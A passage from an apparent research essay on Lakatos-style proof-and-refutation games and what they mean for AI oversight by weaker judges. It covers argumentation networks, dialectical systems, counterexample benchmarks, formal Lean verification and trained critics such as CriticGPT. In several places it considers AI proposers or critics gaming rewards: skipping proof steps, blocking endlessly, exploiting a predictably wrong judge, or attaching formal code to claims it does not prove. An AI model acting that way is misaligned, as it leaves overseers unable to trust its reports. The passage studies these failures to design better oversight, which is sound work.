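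Each move commits its player to something they may have to defend later. The commitments below follow from Confalonieri and colleagues' definitions.

| Move | Player | What the player must now defend |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Proposer | The claim holds for everything its terms cover |
| Counterexample | Critic | The terms cover this case, and the claim fails for it |
| Surrender | Proposer | Nothing |
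| Monster-barring | Proposer | The same wording, with a definition that leaves the case out |
| Monster-adjusting | Proposer | The same wording, with a reading of the case that fits the claim |
| Piecemeal exclusion | Proposer | The claim, except for cases that share a stated property |
| Strategic withdrawal | Proposer | The claim for one class of cases, chosen because examples of it worked |

If the program stores each definition as a separate commitment, a judge can see when monster-barring has changed a definition. The icon version has no move for lemma-incorporation, presumably because an icon has no proof whose steps could fail.

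### Computing which arguments stand

After the game, Pease and colleagues convert what the players have said into a network of arguments and compute which are acceptable. The method comes from Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 represented a dispute as a set of arguments with arrows showing which argument attacks which. There are several ways to compute acceptance. The most cautious starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining arguments are undecided.

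In a short exchange about Goldbach's conjecture, the proposer claims that every even number is the sum of two primes, citing 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5 (argument A). The critic objects that 0 is even and is not the sum of two primes (B). The proposer responds with monster-barring, saying that "even number" meant a positive even number (C). The critic then offers 2, which is positive and even but smaller than 2 + 2, the smallest sum of two primes (D). No sensible definition of "even" excludes 2, so the proposer restricts the claim to even numbers greater than 2 (E).

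| Argument | Attacks | Status after C | Status after D | Status after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every even number is a sum of two primes | – | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| B. 0 is a counterexample | A | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| C. "Even" meant positive and even | B | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| D. 2 is a counterexample | A | – | Accepted | Accepted |
| E. Every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes | – | – | – | Accepted |

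The restricted claim must be added as a new argument. Confalonieri and colleagues point out that standard networks of this kind assume stable definitions and conclusions, while Lakatos's players keep changing both. They therefore interpret only some of the moves in Dung's terms, such as a conjecture, a counterexample that attacks it, and a monster-barring reply that attacks the counterexample.

The computation accepts E because nobody has attacked it. The proposer supported E with three sums, but it would have the same status without them. The result also depends on what counts as an attack. Suppose the critic answers C by saying that mathematicians normally call 0 even. If this reply attacks C and nothing attacks the reply, C is rejected, the counterexample stands, and A is rejected one round earlier. If the two sides' arguments about the word "even" attack each other, both remain undecided,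 and so do B and A. The procedure can therefore keep track of a dispute over a definition, but an overseer would still need a judge to settle it.

Amidei and colleagues say the 2017 game has only defeasible rules, of the form "typically B follows from A", and no strict rules, of the form "B always follows from A". This suits a discussion in which anyone may turn out to be wrong, but it is less suitable for a weak judge, who benefits most from points beyond dispute, such as 40² + 40 + 41 = 41 × 41. A version for oversight would probably need to mark such calculations as settled.

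Pease and colleagues implemented all the stages and demonstrated them on a real mathematical collaboration. The output is the currently accepted proof, which a reader can view alongside the history of how it developed. The demonstration shows that a program can follow the rules. Testing whether the rules lead people to better conclusions would require a comparison with some other way of working. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) describes the game as a plausible codification of how mathematicians proceed, but instead studies what they actually say, using a general method for annotating arguments.

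### A skeptic who asks for smaller steps

A critic can also help when there is no counterexample to offer. The philosopher Dutilh Novaes (2015), in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, treats a mathematical proof as a specialised dialogue between two fictitious people, Prover (the proposer) and Skeptic (the critic). Her model owes much to Lakatos. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises and then puts forward statements that are supposed to follow from them. Skeptic has three moves:

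1. Grant a premise, which need not mean believing it.
2. Offer a counterexample to a step, meaning a case where everything up to that point is true and the next statement is false.
3. Ask for clarification when a step is not clear or compelling enough.

If every step is immune to counterexamples, Prover has a winning strategy, which means that Prover can win whatever Skeptic does within the rules. This is much stronger than acceptance in the Goldbach exchange, where the computation considered only the attacks the critic had made. A judge who watches one exchange sees that this critic failed to refute the claim, but would have to know that no critic could refute it to conclude that the proposer had a winning strategy.

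The request for clarification is the move that makes a proof explicit. In Lakatos's classroom, the hidden lemma in Cauchy's second step came to light only through the cylinder. A Skeptic who had never thought of a cylinder could still have asked why drawing diagonals must produce triangles, and Prover would have had to state the assumption to answer.

Dutilh Novaes uses this move to argue that Prover and Skeptic also cooperate. If the only aim were to avoid counterexamples, Prover would do best to take enormous leaps. Prover could get Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then go straight to Fermat's Last Theorem. Skeptic would have no counterexample, since Andrew Wiles has proved the theorem, but the argument would fail completely as a proof because it would neither persuade nor explain. Competition therefore cannot account for the small steps in good proofs. Dutilh Novaes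 concludes that the two players compete over each step but share the larger aim of finding out, in an illuminating way, whether the conclusion follows. She compares them to the defence and the prosecution in a trial, who oppose each other in a system meant to deliver justice.

This argument is a reason to choose rewards carefully. If a developer trains a proposer only on whether its claims survive counterexamples, the proposer has an incentive to skip steps, since each statement it leaves out is one fewer for the critic to attack. Letting the critic demand more detail would counteract this, but these demands need a limit, because a critic could keep asking forever. In Dutilh Novaes's account, Skeptic does not try to block the conclusion at all costs, and a proof has enough detail when it suits its intended audience. Both conditions are easy to state for two fictitious people of good will,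 but a critic rewarded for winning may not meet the first. The second means that a weaker judge needs smaller steps than an expert would.

Most published proofs have only one voice, but Dutilh Novaes argues that mathematicians have built Skeptic into the method by requiring every step to be free of counterexamples and detailed enough to follow. A commenter on her post objected that this leaves too little of the theory, because the claim that proofs are dialogues is false if taken literally and only a helpful way of thinking about proofs if taken loosely. She replied that a proof "is and is not a dialogue", because it has lost its second speaker but kept features that speaker gave it. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) suggests that mathematicians may present proofs most often in teaching, where the listener wants information and isn't trying to win.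 It also finds an unavoidable adversarial element, in that mathematicians trust only proofs that have gained wide assent.

### Which statements survive in the limit

Amidei and colleagues study which claims would survive if criticism never stopped, and whether anyone could identify them. They use dialectical systems, a mathematical model of trial and error that Roberto Magari introduced in the 1970s. Lakatos's idea that mathematicians constantly refine their knowledge was part of the motivation, but they say the model is far too abstract to represent his philosophy. The model's simplicity makes exact results possible.

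A basic dialectical system has a fixed order in which it proposes statements, a deduction operator H that derives consequences from them, and a symbol c for contradiction. The system adds statements to a list one at a time, while H gradually derives more consequences. When a contradiction appears, the system finds the shortest initial part of the list that produces it and discards the last statement in that part. It then reconsiders all later statements, including those it had discarded earlier.

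The prime-number claim shows how this works. Let P be the statement that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n, and Q the statement that it is composite for some n. The system proposes P first and keeps it. It then proposes Q, derives a contradiction from P and Q, and discards Q because it came later, even though Q is true. Eventually H reaches the case n = 40, which contradicts P on its own. The system then discards P, reconsiders Q, and keeps it.

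The statements that the system accepts at a given stage are its provisional theses. A statement is a final thesis if, from some stage onwards, the system accepts it permanently. The central result is that a proposed statement x becomes a final thesis exactly when

x ∈ A ⇔ c ∉ H(L(x) ∪ {x}),

where A is the set of final theses and L(x) is the set of surviving statements that the system proposed before x. In words, a statement survives if it never leads to a contradiction when combined with the survivors ahead of it.

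The set of final theses is computable in the limit, which means that a program can output a provisional answer about whether each statement survives, revise it a finite number of times, and end with the right answer. In the basic systems, a maximum number of revisions for each statement can be calculated in advance.

There is no general way to tell whether a verdict is final. The maximum doesn't help, because the revisions may stop well before they reach it. If there is a contradiction, it shows up after finitely many steps, but a long wait without one doesn't prove that none will appear. If the system uses ordinary logic and starts from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, then for each arithmetical statement its final theses include either the statement or its negation. A program that could always recognise a final verdict could then decide every such statement,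 and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for any consistent and complete extension of the axioms.

Survival doesn't guarantee truth either. Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth implies that no program can compute in the limit which statements about whole numbers are true. A system of this kind settles every arithmetical question, so it must settle some wrongly, and no contradiction will ever reveal those mistakes. If two statements contradict each other but each is compatible with the earlier survivors, the one the system proposed first survives.

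Some claims, like P, say that every number has a property that a program can check for any given number. If such a claim is false, it has a counterexample that the axioms can confirm, so the system will eventually discard it. The mistakes that remain must be in claims of other forms, such as some claims that a number with a certain property exists, which no single case can refute. So even with unlimited time and a critic that overlooks nothing, the guarantee of truth covers only some kinds of claim.

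Amidei and colleagues also consider systems that revise a refuted statement instead of discarding it, which is closer to what Lakatos had in mind. One of these systems reaches a complete theory of arithmetic that the basic systems cannot reach. But a system that revises may go on repairing a single statement forever. Each repair makes it reconsider everything further down the list, so no later position ever settles. The final theses are then only the consequences of the statements before the one being repaired, and there are none if that statement is first on the list.

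This bears on Alpha's complaint that the class would never finish adding lemmas. If both sides kept repairing a central definition in a long piece of AI reasoning, everything that depends on it would remain unsettled. An overseer with limited time will always be working with provisional theses and needs some other reason to trust them, such as a check on the individual step or evidence of the critic's ability.

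### Rediscovering a concept from polyhedra

Aggarwal and colleagues put a version of the loop into a program that learns. Their test was to recover the idea that eventually explained the exceptions to Euler's formula. Mathematicians now describe a surface with Betti numbers. The number b₀ counts its separate pieces, and b₁ is twice the number of holes for a ring-shaped surface or a sphere. For a surface in one piece, b₂ is 1 if it has two distinct sides, as a sphere does, and 0 if it does not. The modern formula is

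V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

This gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a sphere and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for a torus, the ring-shaped surface that the picture frame also has.

The data consisted of surfaces made of triangles. For each surface, two tables of numbers recorded which vertices each edge joins and which edges surround each triangle. The system received the tables' dimensions, ranks and nullities, the last two being standard quantities from linear algebra. It did not receive V − E + F or the Betti numbers, although both can be written in terms of what it had.

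One agent makes conjectures by controlling a program that fits formulas to data. The program fits several short formulas, each to its own selection of surfaces, and then runs another fit to combine them into a logical statement. A skeptical agent sets the weight of each surface. It could hide the tori until the conjecturing agent has a formula that fits spheres, and then reveal them as counterexamples. The system translates each statement into Lean and scores it 1 if an automated prover finds a proof and 0 otherwise. The round ends when a proved statement also passes some checks that it isn't trivial. The conjecturing agent then receives its largest reward, and the skeptical agent receives an equally large penalty. The conjecturing agent also receives a small reward for longer statements. A round lasts at most fifty statements.

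Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives results for spheres and tori, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In this experiment the prover could assume b₀ = 1 and b₂ = 1, so b₁ was the Betti number left to find.

| Version | Proved statements using V − E + F or b₁ | All statements using b₁ | All statements using V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|
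| Full system | 12.72% (9.83–16.83) | 5.67% (4.50–7.22) | 2.47% (1.07–4.10) |
| Random noise in the prover's score | 7.84% (1.85–16.22) | 1.99% (1.19–2.93) | 1.15% (0.51–1.78) |
| No reward for provability | 7.02% (5.23–8.86) | 3.24% (2.28–4.26) | 2.44% (1.62–3.34) |
| No skeptical agent | 5.90% (3.52–8.87) | 4.63% (3.07–6.18) | 2.39% (0.81–4.21) |
| Conjecturing agent alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The skeptical agent barely changed how often V − E + F appeared, and its effect on b₁ is within the range of uncertainty. Its clearest effect was on proved statements, where it roughly doubled the share that used either concept. The reward for provability had a clearer effect on b₁ than the skeptical agent did. This fits the history, since people spotted V − E + F in tables of solids, while the Betti numbers came from efforts to explain why it varied.

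The zeros in the bottom row don't isolate the effect of lacking a partner, because that version also had no training and chose its settings at random. The confidence intervals come from resampling fifteen test rounds for each version, so they only measure how much results vary between rounds after training. Results could vary more between training runs.

On spheres and tori, only the full system produced a proved statement that connected the two concepts. One such statement is that if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F is not 0, which is true but weaker than Euler's formula, which gives the value 2. Another proved statement requires b₁ to be both 0 and 2, so it is vacuously true, like the diagonal lemma for the cylinder. A conjecture that the prover rejects may still be true. In a dataset of spheres, tori and separate combinations of them, the system conjectured that b₀ = b₂. This holds for every surface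 in the dataset, but the prover scored it 0 because it does not follow from the linear algebra that the prover had as premises.

The choice of cases also mattered. When the researchers added Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces with only one side, the system used Betti numbers much more often. They suggest this was because b₂ could now change while b₀ stayed the same. A critic who can show only spheres and tori cannot separate those two numbers.

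### The comparison with language models

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave the data on spheres and tori to five language models and asked for an interesting formula. They used six prompts with mild hints, and ran each prompt ten times on each model. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the topology in 12 of its 60 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra never did. A seventh prompt contained a much stronger hint, suggesting that the model look for "invariants of shape". With this prompt, Fable succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.6 in three, Opus 4.8 and Astra in one each, and GPT-5.2 Pro in none.

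The failed answers often contained correct mathematics. Opus 4.8 found correct relations between the columns, including one that separated spheres from tori, but then connected them to a topic in number theory. The researchers judged the answers by reading them, and wanted an interpretation as well as a formula. In one run with the strong hint, Astra wrote down V − E + F, identified it as the Euler characteristic and noted that it was always 0 or 2, but the researchers counted this as unsatisfactory because it did not mention the underlying algebra. The small system only had to produce the right combination of symbols, using a vocabulary chosen for the problem, and did not have to interpret them. The comparison therefore shows that the larger models often miss a pattern covered extensively in their training, but not that the small system understands topology better than they do.

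The experiment is at best indirect evidence about oversight. It measures how often the system arrives at concepts that mathematicians already know to be valuable, and nobody in it tries to judge reasoning beyond their own ability. The prover does the checking, and a Lean proof needs no weaker judge to assess it. The skeptical agent never states an objection, and the conjecturing agent never defends or explains a claim. The results mainly concern content, because the full system gives its largest reward only for statements that the prover has proved, and the skeptical agent helps keep the system from settling for trivial ones.

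The version with a noisy score is the closest to having an unreliable judge. In that version, b₁ appeared in 1.99% of statements, compared with 3.24% when there was no reward for provability, though the intervals overlap. The noise was random, so the agents had no consistent error to exploit, as they would with a judge that is predictably wrong about certain arguments.

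## Finding a counterexample and checking that it counts

The skeptical agent in Aggarwal and colleagues' program only had to choose which surfaces to show. In an oversight dialogue, a critic has to find the counterexample, and a judge has to confirm that it refutes the claim. Giving the search to a strong AI and the check to a weaker judge makes sense only if checking is much easier than finding, and how much easier varies by claim.

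Most claims about all cases come with conditions. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, write such a claim as

H(x) ⟹ P(x),

which means that every x that meets the conditions H also has the property P. A counterexample is an x for which H(x) is true and P(x) is false, so the judge has two things to check. The number 2 refutes "every prime number is odd" because it is prime and not odd. The number 8 isn't odd either, but it refutes nothing, since it isn't prime.

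### What the judge has to check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, shows how much harder it can be to find a counterexample than to check one. It concerns maps that send points to points by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, polynomial formulas can also undo the map. An AI system found a counterexample in 2026. A reader can check such a counterexample by confirming that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that two different points land in the same place, so that nothing can undo the map. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* describes this check as quick and straightforward, and the search through a large number of possibilities as the difficult part.

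An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, and checking that result was much harder. Erdős had conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. No single arrangement of points can refute a claim about growth, so the model had to give an infinite series of arrangements and prove that the number of pairs keeps growing faster than Erdős allowed. According to Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on a blog about proof checking in Lean, the argument relied on a deep theorem in number theory, and people first believed it because mathematicians with early access vouched for it. A weak judge could have done little except trust those mathematicians.

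How much a counterexample helps depends largely on the form of the claim.

| Claim | What would refute it | What the judge must check |
|---|---|---|
| n² + n + 41 is prime for every n | n = 40 | One multiplication |
| Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | An even number that is not | Every pair of smaller primes, a finite but possibly enormous list |
| However far one counts, there is a later pair of primes that differ by 2 | A number with no such pair after it | A proof, because the later numbers never end |
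| Some odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors | A proof that no odd number does | The whole proof |
| Most patients recover within a week | A fair sample in which most do not | The count, and how someone chose the sample |

In the second and third rows, the property P itself says that something exists, so the critic can easily name a number but must then show that nothing of the required kind exists for it. In the fourth row, the proposer has the advantage, because an odd number with the stated property would be easy to check, while a critic who thinks there is none must rule out infinitely many numbers. The last claim allows for exceptions, so a single patient who takes a month to recover is not evidence of an error.

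### How well models find counterexamples

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, write that finding a counterexample is hard because it means picking out a specific object from a vast set of candidates. They describe programs that search for counterexamples in graph theory, the study of networks of points and connecting lines. Such a program adds and deletes lines and is rewarded mainly for how strongly the network violates the conjecture. This works well when the conjecture is an inequality, because the reward increases as the program gets closer, but for many claims a near miss looks the same as any other failure.

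Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task of that harder kind in February 2025. Their benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 programming contest submissions that gave wrong answers on at least one input. The model saw the problem and the faulty program and had to produce an input on which the program failed. A script confirmed that the input obeyed the problem's rules, and the faulty program's output was then compared with that of a correct program. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the five models, found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch.

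The gap between those two figures is somewhat misleading, because the 48% is an estimate and the researchers chose programs that were hard to break. They removed 58 that random inputs could break, and gave priority to programs that had passed every official test before another contestant found a flaw. But showing o3-mini the correct program raised its score only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so not knowing the right answer doesn't explain the low scores. In another version, the models wrote a random search and their own slow but simple program to check the results. On average, 35% of attempts then ended with a false counterexample, and the checking program was at fault in 86% of those cases.

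These models are nearly two years old, and later work has treated finding failing inputs as a skill worth building. *CodeHacker* (2026) generates inputs that break incorrect contest programs and adds those inputs to the official tests. It found that the ability to generate valid inputs of this kind distinguishes advanced reasoning models from other models.

*Learning to Disprove* trained models for the task, with Lean as the judge. Training needs a large supply of false claims, and the researchers made them by removing conditions from known theorems. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Without the condition "greater than 2", the claim is false, and 2 is a counterexample. In general, the theorem says that H₁(x) and H₂(x) together imply C(x). After dropping H₁, the model must find an x for which

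H₂(x) ∧ ¬C(x),

meaning that the remaining condition holds and the conclusion fails. This is lemma-incorporation in reverse, since the model has to find the case that explains why the theorem needed the condition.

Any such x must also violate H₁. If it met both conditions, the original theorem would apply and C(x) would be true. The researchers used this fact to give partial credit, with a weight of 0.8 for proving the full counterexample and 0.2 for proving that the dropped condition fails. On held-out problems, models trained with partial credit succeeded on the first attempt about 49% of the time, compared with 43% without it. The method produced 575,039 candidate problems. Some have no solution, because a theorem may hold even without a condition that one proof of it used.

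One small model proposed the counterexample and another wrote a Lean proof that it worked. Both then trained on their successes. For each of three new test sets, the table shows how many problems the trained pair solved and the best result among the other models.

| Test set | Problems | Trained pair, one attempt | Best other model, one attempt | Trained pair, nine attempts | Best other model, nine attempts |
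|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook counterexamples | 1,058 | 222 | 127 | 302 | 224 |
| Steps in attempted proofs | about 3,000 | 213 | 144 | 295 | 234 |
| Theorems translated into Lean with errors | about 3,000 | 174 | 111 | 313 | 249 |

The second row is the closest to Lakatos's local counterexamples, which refute one step of an argument. The trained pair refuted only about 7% of those steps on the first attempt, but the test sets contain errors, so nobody knows how many of the steps have a counterexample.

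Most of the improvement came from training the model that writes proofs. On the textbook problems, the untrained pair succeeded on the first attempt 14.1% of the time. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 15.2%, while training only the proof writer raised it to 19.1%. For these models, writing a proof that Lean could check was a bigger obstacle than coming up with the counterexample.

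A system can require this kind of proof before it accepts an objection. In *Maestro* (2026), which coordinates AI agents that write verified proofs and programs, an agent may object that a statement is false. The objection counts only if Lean accepts a proof of the statement's negation or a concrete example that meets every assumption and violates the statement. An agent may also object that the statement can't be proved because a fact is missing from the assumptions. *Maestro* then tries to derive that fact, and rejects the objection if it succeeds. It records objections without a proof as unverified. A critic can't mislead this type of judge by inventing flaws, but the judge will also ignore a correct objection that the critic can't formalise.

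### When the counterexample is correct but beside the point

Every calculation behind a counterexample can be correct even though the counterexample doesn't address what the claim was about. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how this happens. The researchers collected open conjectures from recent mathematics papers in a dataset called OpenConjecture, then picked 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol made the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro attempted the conjectures still unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro made the third attempt.

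The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Each answer went to a fresh copy of the model that produced it for review, and 84% passed. No specialists checked the answers, and the solver and the reviewer may make the same mistakes, so these are not counts of solved problems.

| Attempt | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 33 |
| Second | 15 | 11 |
| Third | 6 | 11 |

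About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two attempts were ones a specialist would routinely try, and the rest were standard variations on familiar examples. Some were extremely simple. A model refuted one conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has only one element. Another used a one-point network and labelled it a "literal counterexample". The third attempt was the only one in which most counterexamples (five of six) involved a choice that the reviewing model rated as non-obvious.

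The instructions told the models to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. Several answers still included a paragraph headed "Scope", which explained that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and then listed amendments that would save it. In these answers, the critic supplied the amendments that the proposer would otherwise offer in reply. Jenne and colleagues suspect that the authors had meant at least some of the amended versions all along.

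They also had the reviewing model assess whether the authors might have implicitly excluded each counterexample. It judged this plausible for what they call "a significant portion" of those from the first two attempts. In one review, the model described a counterexample as exploiting a missing geometric condition instead of refuting the intended conjecture. These judgements also came from a model, which could be wrong about what the authors had in mind.

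Part of the problem is that conjectures in papers are seldom self-contained. An assumption may appear twenty pages earlier in the introduction, or be left out because everyone in the field takes it for granted. Jenne and colleagues used a model to extract the necessary context for each conjecture, but another model often rated the result insufficient, even after they revised the instructions and tried stronger models. These missing assumptions resemble the hidden lemmas that Lakatos's pupils found in a proof, except that they belong to the conjecture itself.

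One example is the claim that every finite group contains an element of prime order, meaning an element that first returns to the identity after a prime number of repetitions. The trivial group is a counterexample, and an easy one to check, because its only element is the identity, which has order 1. The proposer may reply that "group" obviously meant a group with more than one element. A judge would be right to accept this, because the amended claim is a standard theorem. But a proposer could give the same kind of reply to protect a claim with a serious flaw, which would be monster-barring.

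Calculation can't settle this, because both sides accept the calculation and disagree about what the claim was. The judge has to look at other evidence, such as the definitions the proposer gave beforehand, the cases they had worked through, and how much the amendment excludes. Adding "with more than one element" excludes only the trivial group, while adding a missing condition in geometry may exclude most of the objects the conjecture covered. A judge from outside the field may not be able to tell whether specialists would have assumed the condition.

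A judge who always reads claims literally will reward critics for collecting trivial exceptions, and may throw out good work. Jenne and colleagues looked for instances where a reviewing model had rejected a proof because of an extreme case that the authors probably never meant to include. If the judge instead always accepts the proposer's explanation, no claim will ever be refuted. A partial solution is to send the amended claim straight back to the critic. If the amendment was harmless, a critic with a serious objection should be able to find a counterexample to the new version too.

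The median first attempt at a conjecture cost $0.97, and the median third attempt cost $1.71. Paying a specialist to work out what a paper meant costs far more. With counterexamples this cheap, an overseer could face more disputes about meaning than people have time to settle.

### What is left to examine in a formal proof

A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, but not whether the formal statement is the one its author meant to write. The conclusion of one theorem in *Learning to Disprove* was that the fourteenth term of a sequence is not 523, so a counterexample had to be a sequence whose fourteenth term *is* 523. In an earlier draft, the target was mistakenly a sequence whose fourteenth term is *not* 523. A model supplied one whose fourteenth term is 0, and the researchers marked the answer correct. A reader, Terry Ding, later pointed out the error.

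The largest test of formal proof so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

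Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.) They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which had appeared the week before:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
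3. The theorem that the code proves is that statement and not a similar one.
4. The proof is valid.

Programs can deal with the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and found that they matched. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. This variety matters because Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an assumption.

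Only people can apply the first criterion, but the theorem statements they have to read take up only about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers and the number 1, and places every other zero of the zeta function on the line where the real part is ½. The article removes one exclusion at a time to see what difference it makes. If the negative even numbers are no longer excluded, the statement is false, because the zeta function is 0 at −2.

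The formal statement also excludes the number 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give it about −0.977 there. Two mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the first version of the statement did not exclude 1. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have been a counterexample that had nothing to do with prime numbers. *The Twenty Lines* quotes David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, the mathematicians who built the construction, as writing that their conjecture would then have been "trivially false!" Because the value is not 0, the statement means the same with or without the extra condition.

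Reading twenty lines is enough only for someone who trusts the terms in them. The meaning of "riemannZeta", for example, depends on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib. Experts had examined those definitions before any proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, and mathematicians have studied the zeta function for more than 150 years. If an AI system proved a theorem about a concept it had invented the same week, nobody would have such experience to check the definition against. A critic could still help by looking for objects that the definition wrongly includes or excludes.

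Formal code can also be attached to a claim it doesn't prove. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 papers with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of the papers claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main result in its code is a narrower corollary. A judge who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily conclude, wrongly, that it proved the conjecture.

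### Failing tests, cases and observations

The closest equivalent to a counterexample outside mathematics is a failing test for a program. An input on which the program gives the wrong output refutes the claim that the program works, and running it takes seconds. The judge must also know that the input is allowed and what the correct output is. Even with contest problems, Sinha and colleagues discarded 152 of their 647 because grading them needed a special environment, for instance because several different outputs were correct.

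*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) makes such refutations stricter. A language model proposes a kind of input that should break the program, and the system tries to prove that the program violates its specification on such inputs. This could go wrong if no input fits the model's description, because anything is true of the members of an empty set, as with the diagonals of Lakatos's cylinder. The system therefore also tries to prove a contradiction about the same inputs, and rejects the refutation if it succeeds. It can't establish whether the specification describes what the user wanted.

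A counterexample may be useful even when nobody has proved it valid. *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) gave three models 118 faulty programs to repair, each with an error message and a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 37 programs with counterexamples from a baseline and 46 with counterexamples from a generator trained to produce them. DeepSeek-V4 improved from 14 to 23, and Qwen3-Coder from 16 to 18. The counterexamples didn't have to be proved valid because the repaired programs would be checked anyway, but a judge who has to decide whether the original program was wrong needs more than an unproven counterexample.

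The advantage shrinks quickly when the test is unreliable. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the reasoning that models gave for their answers by turning it into a small program and altering the question. The reasoning counted as supported if the program's output matched the model's own answer to the altered question. However, the model answered only 28.6% of the altered questions correctly, so sound reasoning often failed the test. The test supported 54.5% of correct reasoning and 16.4% of wrong reasoning. Support was therefore about 3.3 times as likely for correct reasoning as for wrong, while a lack of support was only about 1.8 times as likely for wrong reasoning as for correct. The researchers let support raise an answer's ranking but never let a refutation lower it.

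This is the opposite of mathematics, where one failure refutes a general claim that forty successes could not prove. A counterexample is decisive only because a correct calculation never refutes a true claim. The more often true claims fail a test, the less the judge can learn from a failure.

A counterexample to a definition or a moral rule is a case that only people's judgement can test. Drucker and Mahowald's human raters rejected most of the cases that a model offered. Delegating the search to a model is still worthwhile, because a person can consider in a minute a case they might never have thought of. But two reasonable judges may disagree about a case, and they have no calculation to settle it.

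In science a counterexample is an observation, and accepting it means trusting the instruments and all the background assumptions. In 2011 physicists in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, which would have refuted a central claim of relativity. The cause was a badly connected cable. In the nineteenth century, Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's theory, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing it. There was no such planet, and the theory was wrong. In both cases defenders of the theory blamed something else, and it took further measurements in the first and a new theory of gravity in the second to find out whether they were right.

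## Training critics to find real flaws

When a critic's objection is an input meant to break a program, a developer can run the program on that input and reward the critic if the program fails. Much of the reasoning that needs oversight cannot be tested this way, so most trained critics write their objections in prose, typically after reading a question and an answer. The main designs differ in how they decide whether to reward an objection.

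### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model without a reward, by having it imitate critiques that people had written, mostly of short summaries. One passage described a quiet king who did every job himself, and ended by naming him as Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The gain was similar for summaries that other people had made deliberately misleading.

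The same model also learned to say yes or no when asked whether an answer had a flaw. These verdicts suggested that it could detect flaws it did not describe, and the gap between detecting and describing flaws did not clearly shrink in larger models. A "yes" without an explanation is of little use to a judge because it gives the judge nothing to check.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to computer code and reinforcement learning. They trained OpenAI's CriticGPT as follows:

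1. A contractor inserts a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT wrote, describes the bug, and confirms that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered program, noting whether each one mentions the bug and whether it invents others.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
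4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic so that its critiques score highly with the reward model.

The inserted bug gives contractors something definite to look for. McAleese and colleagues worried that without one, contractors would struggle to check obscure complaints or notice what a critique had missed. Contractors agreed with one another less on unaltered programs, and training on those ratings produced worse critics.

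On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human critics had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

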